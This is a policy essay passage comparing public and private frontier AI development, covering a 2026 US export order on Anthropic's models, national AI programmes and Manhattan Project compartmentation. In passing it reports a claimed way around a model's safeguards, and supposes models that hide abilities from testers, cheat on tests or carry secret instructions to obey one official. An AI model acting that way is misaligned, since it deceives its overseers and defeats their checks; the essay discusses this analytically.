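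The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a particular company that it needs a licence to export something. Such letters take effect immediately, without the usual public consultation on a new rule. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

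The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, a regulation, covers military-intelligence uses by a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not identify any such use.

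The government also had to treat using a model as a kind of export. Under US rules, an American company "exports" controlled technology if it releases that technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. But Fable's users saw only its answers, not its weights or code, and the department had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not.

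The controls lasted 18 days. About two weeks after the order, the department let organisations on an approved list and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). A letter of 30 June then removed the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

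Just Security noted that the government at first published neither the order nor the reason for it. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, but the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The public had to learn the reasons from the people arguing about them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

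*Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) summarises Anthropic's very different account. The company said officials had described one limited method to it, and only verbally, which involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. According to MLex, it later said the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers.

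An export lawyer argues in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if foreigners might gain dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious choice is to cut off access first and examine the technical evidence afterwards. This argument is reasonable and could justify a few days of haste, but it is harder to see why officials could not publish a short explanation once the model was offline.

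Their silence made it difficult to rule out a political motive. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* recounts that in March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but if it was, the government committed the kind of abuse that Thierer fears from public ownership without owning any shares in the company.

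The order also shows a limit to Bostrom's protections. A foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept all their shares on 12 June but lost access to the company's best models. Bostrom recognises that a host government might restrict sales in this way, but none of his measures against seizure would prevent it.

### Is this more accountable than public ownership?

The Commerce Department was only weakly accountable for the order by Bovens's definition. It did not properly justify its decision in public, and no independent body had to review the evidence before the order took effect. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, though the lawsuit may not have been the reason.

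Even so, outsiders learned far more than they would have from a secret national project. Anthropic had customers to reassure and money to lose, so it announced the order the same day. Journalists could compare the government's account with the company's, and experts could ask why GPT-5.5 was still available. Amazon's part in the affair also somewhat supports Forethought's view that companies can find faults in each other's models, although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor. In a secret state laboratory, a director could have withdrawn the model with one internal message, and an employee who objected might have had to break the law to tell anyone.

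But the public knew about the order mainly because Anthropic chose to speak. A company that depended on defence contracts might have complied quietly. Private ownership also makes the developer's own decisions harder to challenge. ARIA is subject to a public auditor and an ombudsman, but someone who thought Anthropic had released Fable too early could not ask either to investigate. Private development is therefore more accountable than a secret national project, but probably less accountable than a public laboratory that publishes its rules and test results.

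Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework for such orders, with clear standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar days before the letter arrived. He thought the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. Under a law like that, the department would have had to show the assessors its evidence and apply the same test to GPT-5.5. Anthropic could then have responded to a finding, and a court would have had a standard for judging it.

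## Can a small public team reach the frontier?

Supporters and opponents of a government developer both assume that a government could build a frontier model if it tried. Advocates of a protected unit expect a small team to be able to build one, because small teams decide quickly and are easier to keep secure. But a small team can still need an enormous amount of computing power, and governments have found it much easier to set up such teams than to pay for the computers they need.

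The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how few people it can take to build a very good model. Its report on V3, a model it released in December 2024, credits about 200 people, including business staff. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure covered only the rental value of the chips during the run, not salaries or earlier experiments, though many commentators concluded from it that frontier AI had become cheap. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before DeepSeek existed.

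### What frontier computing costs

Companies rarely publish what they spend on training, so outsiders have to estimate it. The largest known training run in mid-2025 was for xAI's Grok 3, which used about 4 × 10^26 operations, some 20 times as many as GPT-4. This estimate is from the research institute Epoch AI and appears in Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* Given the paper's figures for the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, a laboratory would need roughly $3 billion to $5 billion of chips to finish such a run in 100 days, depending on the numerical precision used.

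The chips last for several years and a laboratory can rent them, so a single model costs less than this. But researchers also need chips to test ideas, and the cost keeps rising. Abecassis and colleagues project that just one leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. Data centres have also grown, and by mid-2025 developers were planning sites of 3.4 gigawatts in Abilene, Texas, and 4.5 gigawatts in Homer City, Pennsylvania. Each would use about as much power as several nuclear reactors produce.

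Salaries cost much less than chips. If a government paid 300 researchers £1 million a year each, far more than any civil servant earns, it would spend £300 million a year. South Korea plans to spend about seven times that amount on chips for a single project. A cap on headcount may help a laboratory work well, but it reduces the total cost very little.

### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

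Berg and Ho estimated how large a model the United States could train by the end of 2027 if it gave AI the priority it once gave the moon landing. They assumed that the government would merge the private sector's computing into one project and that money and political support would be plentiful. NASA's spending peaked at about 0.8 per cent of US economic output during the Apollo programme. The same share today would be $244 billion a year.

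They then calculated what that money would buy over three years. They assumed that 80 per cent would go on chips, that the computing power available for a given price would rise by 30 per cent a year, and that the finished cluster would run for 100 days at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. This gives a training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

In a second calculation, if Nvidia's revenue kept growing as it had been, the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027, enough for around 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho's headline estimate, 2 × 10^29, falls between the two results. It is about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3 and 10,000 times that used to train GPT-4.

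Running all those chips in one place would take about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could secure that much power. Power companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and officials could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. Berg and Ho estimate that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

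Berg and Ho acknowledge that their estimate leaves out several obstacles. A war over Taiwan might inspire a national project but also cut off its supply of chips. Such a large chip order could push up prices. Developers also normally scale up their models in stages, with trial runs that take time however much money they have. The estimate does not include staff.

Some of the assumptions are also out of date. No national project has begun, so three years of government spending can't fit in before the end of 2027. Five American companies expect to invest $700 billion or more in 2026, nearly three times the annual budget that Berg and Ho imagined, though not all of that investment is for AI. A US project would therefore need little new money. Its main contribution would be to combine chips that companies already own, which Berg and Ho think would give it four to five times as much computing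 power as the largest single developer and bring progress forward by about a year. Only a government with leading AI companies in its territory could do this.

### The Genesis Mission

Officials often compare the Genesis Mission with the Manhattan Project. President Trump created the mission by executive order in November 2025, and Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, directs it. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing and access to their models.

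Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, and until 11 December the department is funded at the previous year's level. In the spring the department's chief of staff said it had been hard to define "exactly how much it is we need", according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.

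Some of the money for Genesis may come at the expense of other science. In Liu (2026), *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, a former White House official worries that the administration launched Genesis while proposing to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 55 per cent. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

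The mission spreads its money widely. In July the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). By October the total had reached 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Most teams have nine months to show results before they compete for more money, and the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about a tenth to get it. The largest award in July was $60 million over three years for a project that will use AI to help design, build and run nuclear reactors.

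Genesis is a large government programme for using AI in science, and it resembles the Manhattan Project mostly in which department runs it. Its projects do not amount to building a frontier model. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* lists models that predict veterans' health risks, simulated copies of power grids, and AI tools for designing weapons components. These could be very useful, but they are specialised, and for general-purpose AI the researchers can use what companies supply.

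### Britain's two small bets

The UK announced its Fundamental AI Research Lab in March 2026 with up to £40 million over six years, or about £6.7 million a year. DeepMind's former budget, which the Tony Blair Institute uses as a benchmark, was about £1 billion a year, or 150 times as much. The lab will also get computing time worth "tens of millions of pounds", which narrows the gap but leaves it large.

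The government does not pretend that the lab can compete on size. Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation* (2026) reports that the lab is meant to "rethink how AI tools are built", for example to stop models from making things up. This is a sensible use of £40 million, because a new idea can be cheap to find. But turning it into a frontier model would probably be expensive, and a company with more chips might well do that first.

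The Sovereign AI unit has much more money, £500 million, but invests it in other people's companies. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes it as a venture capital fund with the power of the state behind it. The companies it invests in get visa decisions within a working day, and start-ups can apply for up to a million hours of chip time, equivalent to about 400 chips running for 100 days. At the efficiency Epoch assumes, a start-up could use that time to train a model with roughly a fifth of the computing used for Apertus and less than 1 per cent of that used for Grok 3.

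Later in 2026 the government published a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, including £750 million for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chip-making (SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*). This would help British researchers a great deal, but the £750 million is less than DeepMind used to spend in a year.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea has tried more directly. In June 2025 it began a contest to build Korean models that would perform about 95 per cent as well as the world's best. Companies competed in rounds, officials eliminated the weakest teams, and the remaining teams got government-owned chips.

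The contest soon showed how hard it is for officials to choose between developers. In January 2026 they dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, because it had adapted foreign models and the rules required teams to build their models from scratch (The Korea Herald, *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*). In August they eliminated Motif, a start-up whose model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. The three surviving teams' models scored 37, 35 and 31. Motif objected and asked to see the detailed marks (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

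The marking scheme helps to explain the result. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, but only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on them, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). User evaluations counted for 25 points, with a gap of 5. A team with the best benchmark results could therefore have lost its whole advantage because users disliked its model. The ministry said it wanted models that people could use, which is a reasonable aim for public money but is different from reaching the frontier.

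By then the ministry doubted that the contest could meet its original target. Around May and June it had consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on an entirely different scale. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, blamed the speed of progress since Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April. "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?" he asked (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*). Two days earlier Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, had argued that American and Chinese AI were already advancing when the contest began, and that Korea lacked a strategy (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

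The government will continue the contest but also start a separate frontier project in March 2027. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, and take shares in return. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would go towards 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and the rest towards training data. Companies would have to match the state's investment. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for AI chips, data and training specialists (The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026)), so the project may get slightly less than the ministry wanted.

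On Epoch's assumptions about prices, Korea's chip money could pay for a 100-day training run of about 6 × 10^26 operations, around one and a half times the size of the run for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Korea could therefore do in 2027 or 2028 what a leading American company did two or three years earlier. Better training methods would make the Korean model more capable than Grok 3, and matching funds could double the size of the training run, but competitors will also improve their models. The government's stated aim of competing with the leading Chinese open models is much more realistic than catching up with the American companies.

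In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says that the first contest was also an attempt to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A goal of matching the best model of the day can become unreachable before a project receives its first chips. Choi wants the government to state what the new project should achieve and how long it will take.

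### What Abu Dhabi built

The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research body, came closer to the frontier than most public developers. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Falcon briefly led a popular ranking of open models. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of GPT-4's.

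The institute then turned to smaller models. Its Falcon 3 family of December 2024 had at most 10 billion weights, and the Falcon-H1 family of May 2025 had at most 34 billion. Small models are cheaper to run and work on ordinary devices, so this may have been the right choice. But a government with a capable laboratory and few budget constraints had stopped trying to match the size of the leading models.

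| Programme | Public commitment | Who directs the work | Is it trying to build a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion from federal agencies | Department of Energy, through about 300 separate teams | No, it builds specialised scientific models |
| UK Fundamental AI Research Lab | Up to £40 million over six years, plus computing | Researchers chosen by a review panel | No, it looks for new methods |
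| UK Sovereign AI unit | £500 million | The start-ups it supports | No |
| South Korea's model contest | Government chips, about 1,000 in late 2026 | Competing companies, with officials as judges | It was at first, but now aims at industrial uses |
| South Korea's frontier project | 4.7 trillion won planned | A developer the ministry has yet to choose | Yes |
| Abu Dhabi's Falcon | No published total | A state research institute | Not in its recent models |

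### Does protection help a unit deliver?

None of these programmes combines a large budget with freedom from ordinary rules, as a protected unit would. Advocates of such a unit therefore rely on earlier successes in other fields.

Lockheed's U-2 spy plane is one of the most impressive examples of what a small team can achieve. President Eisenhower approved it in November 1954, it first flew in August 1955, and it flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Lockheed built the first aircraft for less than the contract price. Kelly Johnson's team worked under rules like those he later wrote down.

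But the team also had a fixed target, since the aircraft had to fly higher than Soviet defences could reach, and it did not have to build its own engine because Pratt & Whitney already made a suitable one. A public AI laboratory could likewise buy its chips from Nvidia, but it would have to compete for them with companies willing to spend far more, and its target would move every few months.

The UK's Vaccine Taskforce is British ministers' preferred example. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence attribute the Vaccine Taskforce's success to clear numerical aims, power over several departments, a ring-fenced budget, fast approval from ministers and a willingness to risk failure. Both advocate a stronger AI policy, and one is a former Treasury adviser. Their explanation is plausible, but the taskforce mostly bought and helped to manufacture vaccines that companies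 and universities had invented. Its success is better evidence that a protected unit can negotiate and buy well than that it can do frontier research.

Coleman and Lawrence seem to recognise this. They want Britain's new AI Taskforce, which the government modelled on the vaccine taskforce, to offer American companies data centre sites in return for guaranteed access to their models. They do not ask it to train a frontier model.

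The AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, is a closer comparison because it had to hire AI researchers. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by the investor Ian Hogarth, when the science department employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher. The taskforce soon recruited senior people from DeepMind and OpenAI, with salaries of up to about £145,000, which was high for the civil service but low for the industry. The institute was later one of the few organisations to which Anthropic gave access to Mythos before its release.

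This is evidence that experts will accept lower pay for interesting public work, but it may not apply to a laboratory that trains models. Testers at the institute can work on the world's best models because companies lend them to it. Engineers at a public laboratory with a tenth of the usual computing power would have to accept worse models as well as lower pay.

### When a new government changes its mind

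Protected funding matters most for computers, which take years to plan and build. In October 2023 the UK government chose Edinburgh as the site of a new national supercomputer. The government that took office in July 2024 cancelled the £800 million project within weeks, saying its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. By then the University of Edinburgh had reportedly spent £31 million on a building for the computer. In June 2025 the same government revived the project with up to £750 million. A private developer that lost a year like this would have fallen a generation of models behind.

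Britain's departments have been no more permanent. In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished the three-year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on his first day as prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presents the reorganisation as a way to build a stronger, more strategic centre of government. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, while a new business and science department took over much of the old department's other work. The two now share control of the Sovereign AI unit.

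Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate from the Institute for Government, a think tank, that a new department costs at least £15 million at first and much more in lost productivity. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when ministers reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, then chair of ARIA, called the decision "a big mistake". Its defenders argue that a powerful business minister can win more money for science, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* explains, and the AI Security Institute may benefit from being closer to the prime minister.

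The episode supports part of the case for a protected unit. Ministers could move the AI Security Institute with an announcement because it was part of a department. They could not have abolished ARIA that way because Parliament had made it a separate legal body. But legal status would not have saved the Edinburgh supercomputer, which needed money that no law required the government to provide.

### The failures nobody writes books about

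The famous successes are also a biased sample. Suppose governments set up 100 protected units and 20 achieve something remarkable. Historians study those 20 and find that nearly all had a strong leader, a secure budget and few rules. The other 80 may have had the same things, so the finding doesn't show that these features lead to success. To learn whether protection works, researchers have to compare protected and unprotected units, including those that failed.

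Failures are hard to find because people have little reason to publicise them, and officials can keep the secret ones secret. Some of the Skunk Works' failures are now public. In the 1950s it worked on a spy plane fuelled by liquid hydrogen, which the Air Force cancelled after Johnson concluded that it could never fly far enough. The D-21, a later drone, flew four missions over China between 1969 and 1971, and none succeeded. Both projects had the same company, leader and working methods as the U-2.

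Leaders tend to protect the projects they care about most and give them the best people and first claim on supplies. The Vaccine Taskforce worked during an emergency, when almost everyone in government wanted it to succeed. Its results may owe as much to that support as to its structure. A unit with the same structure might get much less help in a quieter year.

Current programmes are a better guide than past projects such as the U-2 because they weren't chosen for their success. The Korean contest produced a model that officials ranked tenth in the world, but it then eliminated the model's developer and had to be completely redesigned. Such mixed results are probably more typical of public AI programmes than the U-2's success.

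My best reading of the evidence would be wrong to call protection useless.

Separate legal status and freedom to set pay seem to help a unit recruit and survive, but so far they have not given a public laboratory enough computing power to compete.

### Could AI agents replace the staff?

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might let a government manage with fewer researchers. They can already write code, run experiments and summarise the results, which is much of the routine work at an AI laboratory.

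The Genesis Mission depends heavily on this idea. Huxiu reports that the Department of Energy wants AI to read papers, propose hypotheses, plan experiments and operate laboratory equipment, and that it gives the chosen teams software for running agents. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. Even if agents doubled the output of a public AI laboratory, they would presumably do the same for its competitors, who would still have more chips.

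The Korean contest provides some indirect evidence that small teams can compete. Motif, a start-up, beat teams led by LG and SK Telecom on the outside index, so an organisation's size does not determine how good its model is. But this does not show that agents were the reason Motif did better.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that a lot of human work remains. Gil told FedScoop that preparing scientific data for AI still takes "a huge amount of effort", even after national laboratories had converted hundreds of datasets. Some delays also don't depend on staff. If a trial run takes six weeks, an agent has to wait as long for the result as a person would.

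Agents also need chips of their own, so using them saves on salaries but takes more computing. This suits a government with plenty of chips and too few researchers. Britain would gain less because it has strong researchers but little computing.

A government outside the United States would also have to worry about losing access to American models. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it cut off the AI Security Institute along with everyone else abroad, according to Coleman and Lawrence. A British laboratory that had replaced half its engineers with those models would have lost half its engineering capacity within hours. It could use open models instead, but these are usually less capable.

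Replacing staff with AI agents would also remove people who might object to what a programme was doing. In a team of 300, somebody might tell an inspector after noticing that a model had secret instructions to obey one official. A team of 30 has fewer people who could notice, and its agents might report the problem only if their instructions allowed it.

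## What compartmentation protects and what it costs the work

Compartmentation limits how much one disloyal or careless person can give away, but it also limits how many colleagues can see an error in time to correct it. A government that replaced most of its researchers with AI agents would face a similar tradeoff, because fewer people could leak its secrets or notice a mistake.

### A simple calculation of leaks and errors

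Suppose each of n people in a secret programme has the same small probability p of leaking something in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1 per cent, a programme of 100 people has about a 10 per cent chance of a leak each year, and a programme of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance.

The same formula applies to finding errors. If each reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 18 per cent with 10 reviewers and 87 per cent with 100. These probabilities are illustrative, and the real ones would depend on the reviewers and the flaw.

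Now suppose the programme of 1,000 people splits into ten compartments of 100. In each compartment, ten people know enough to review its work. Without the compartments, all 100 reviewers could review all of the programme's work.

| | One undivided programme | Ten compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody leaks in a year | 63% | 63% |
| Chance that a particular secret gets out | 63% | 10% |
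| Reviewers who can examine a particular piece of work | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that one of them spots a flaw in it | 87% | 18% |

Splitting a programme into ten compartments doesn't make its staff more loyal, so the chance that someone leaks stays the same. But a single leaker can give away everything in an undivided programme, whereas the chance that all ten compartments leak in the same year is less than one in a billion.

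The table understates how much compartments hinder the work, because some flaws can be found only by comparing facts from two compartments. An evaluation team might know that a model does badly at writing malicious code, while an operations team knows that it does this very well. Only someone with both facts would suspect the model of hiding its abilities from its testers. A few people in the programme office could be allowed to combine such facts, but a spy among them could expose the whole programme.

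The calculation also assumes that one person's leak or discovery doesn't make another's more or less likely. But reviewers with the same training tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to everyone with that training, and each reviewer has a 4 per cent chance of spotting any of the others. Each reviewer's average chance of spotting a flaw is still 2 per cent, but 100 reviewers now have only a 49 per cent chance of catching a given flaw, and adding another thousand would barely help. Copies of a single AI agent would probably be an extreme case of shared blind spots.

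Leakers may also have something in common, such as a political loyalty, so a programme could lose secrets from many compartments at once, as the Manhattan Project did.

### Groves's rule and its critics

General Groves wanted each person on the Manhattan Project to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how thoroughly the army applied this rule. Staff worked in small teams that could not discuss or inspect each other's work. Officials divided up the blueprints of the production plants and told suppliers not to make and assemble an item at the same site. Groves thought the rule also improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting".

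Scientists at different sites needed special arrangements to talk to each other. In June 1943 Groves agreed rules with Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and Arthur Compton, who ran the one in Chicago. The rules named who could exchange information and listed what they could discuss, which excluded production reactors, weapons and the timetable.

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, later told Congress that compartments had stopped scientists from realising they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. He thought the United States could have had the bomb 18 months sooner, but nobody put two and two together "because the two two's were in a different compartment". Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that working under compartmentation was like having "three hands tied behind your back".

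Szilard was an outspoken opponent of the policy, and his estimate cannot be tested. James Franck's view is more persuasive because he saw both sides. In September 1945 he admitted that the army had needed to be strict about secrecy, but thought it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to accept much more openness inside Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, people there could read a document if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily, and the laboratory did not regulate conversation. It also held a weekly colloquium about the work, which Groves complained covered too much of the project. He and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, Ben Diven, a physicist who attended, remembers that hundreds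 of people could come and that Oppenheimer insisted they could discuss everything.

Diven remembers slightly more openness than there was. Groves still banned talk of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, though Los Alamos badly needed this information. The openness also applied only inside the fence. Censors read the scientists' letters, guards controlled the gates, and until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Los Alamos was in effect one large, closely guarded compartment, where many people could review a difficult problem but fewer could leak it than if the whole project had known.

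### What the spies obtained

At least three people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission, passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, supplied material that confirmed and added to Fuchs's information. David Greenglass, an army machinist, gave information to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* notes that none of the three knew the other two were spying.

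Stricter compartments than Oppenheimer's would probably not have stopped Fuchs, who worked in the Theoretical Division and needed to understand the design to do his job. Greenglass, a machinist, was presumably not allowed into the colloquium but still found information to pass on. Hall might have gained more from the colloquium, where he could learn about work outside his own group.

Soviet intelligence also had sources at Berkeley, in Chicago and at a reactor project in Canada. Another source described gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium. Groves's rule prevented staff at these sites from combining what they knew, but Soviet intelligence could combine its sources' reports in Moscow. It may have had a broader view of the project than most of the Americans working on it.

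Most of the spies volunteered because they believed in communism, so their leaks were not independent. The Department of Energy's historians think it unlikely that anyone could have kept them all out. They estimate that espionage brought forward the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, by at least 12 to 18 months. If Szilard was right, compartments delayed the United States by about as much time as the spies saved the Soviet Union.

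The army kept German and Japanese spies out of the project, but compartmentation was only part of the reason. The authorities caught most German agents in the United States quickly, and neither Germany nor Japan had a network of sympathisers comparable to the Soviet Union's.

The secrecy also gave the project away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to warn Stalin. If AI researchers stopped publishing and attending conferences, their absence would be a similar clue.

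Groves's officers overestimated their success. They dealt with more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorised people, mostly by accident, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). But the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the page, then newly declassified. A programme can't judge its security by the number of spies it has caught. Groves's security forces caught none at Los Alamos, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015).

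Compartments also tend to break down when they are inconvenient. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls visiting Los Alamos after the war and finding the library's secret documents in a vault with armed guards outside. A colleague who was deciding which papers to declassify had grown tired of walking there, so he kept a copy of every document in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman, who picked locks for fun, managed to open them.

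### The workers who had not heard about criticality

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thousands of people enriched uranium without knowing what it was for. Officials gave workers at one plant a plausible but false account of the process and its product. The secrecy protected the secret of the bomb, but left people unable to recognise an important danger in the material they handled.

If enough uranium-235 is close together, each atom that splits can cause at least one more to split, and the reaction sustains itself. Physicists call this criticality. Water slows neutrons, the particles that split the atoms, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. Uranium in solution can therefore reach criticality in much smaller amounts than dry uranium, as RobertLovesPi's *How Richard Feynman Saved Eastern Tennessee from Getting Nuked* explains.

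Feynman later described finding workers moving containers of green uranium solution around the plant, and large numbers of boxes stored together. The physicist Emilio Segrè had already reported a problem, but Feynman thought the situation was worse. The army did not want him to explain the danger to the workers. He replied, as his superiors had advised, that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the workers knew about it, and the army then let him tell them. Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman* quotes part of his account.

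Feynman was a gifted storyteller and the hero of this story, and these versions are secondhand, from personal websites. An accident would have been more likely to kill nearby workers with radiation than to destroy eastern Tennessee. But it is believable that the people storing the boxes did not know about criticality, even though the plant's designers probably did.

Oak Ridge had tens of thousands of potential reviewers, but most of them had no chance of spotting this flaw, and a thousand more like them would not have helped. Something similar could happen in an AI programme if managers did not tell the technicians running a test that an earlier model had cheated on it.

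### Why managers might choose not to look

Secrecy can also help research, because people will try ideas they would be afraid to propose openly. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) distinguish external secrecy, which hides an agency's work from the outside world, from internal secrecy, which hides it from colleagues and even superiors. They use a principal–agent model, a mathematical description of a manager who delegates work to someone who knows more about it.

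Suppose, for example, that a controversial experiment has an expected benefit of 6 points each for the manager and the researcher. A manager who approves it can expect 8 points of blame, and so will refuse. If the researcher goes ahead in secret, the researcher takes 5 points of blame and the manager, who can truthfully say they did not know, takes only 1. Both come out ahead, the researcher by 1 point and the manager by 5.

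In this example the manager is better off not checking, even if checking is free and perfectly accurate, because a manager who discovered the experiment would have to stop it or take the blame for it. If the experiment shows promise, the researcher brings the evidence to the manager, who can then approve a full project with much less risk. Joseph and Poznansky find that the manager can be better off not checking even when manager and researcher want exactly the same thing.

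Joseph and Poznansky argue that internal secrecy helped two CIA programmes from the early Cold War survive their first stage, when an open agency would probably have rejected them. CORONA produced the first American reconnaissance satellites, which could photograph Soviet territory without endangering a pilot. MKULTRA was an attempt to master mind control, partly by drugging people without their knowledge. Its exposure in the 1970s influenced intelligence reforms and congressional oversight for decades.

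This is a good explanation of why secret agencies produce both brilliant inventions and shameful failures. We can't infer from it how often each happens, because Joseph and Poznansky chose their cases to illustrate the mechanism.

Small secret studies are riskier for AI than for satellites. Studying a satellite can't do much harm, because the danger comes with the launch, but a trial that gives an AI model new hacking abilities could itself cause an accident. Keeping the trial secret would also make leaders less accountable, because they would have a reason to avoid learning facts they might later have to explain.

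### Defence sites that were too secret to protect

Even the people who protect a secret programme may not know enough to do it well. In 2005 the US Department of Defense set up a programme to protect its essential facilities and systems, and the following year it began listing them so that experts could examine each one for weaknesses. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the list left out some of the most sensitive facilities and systems.

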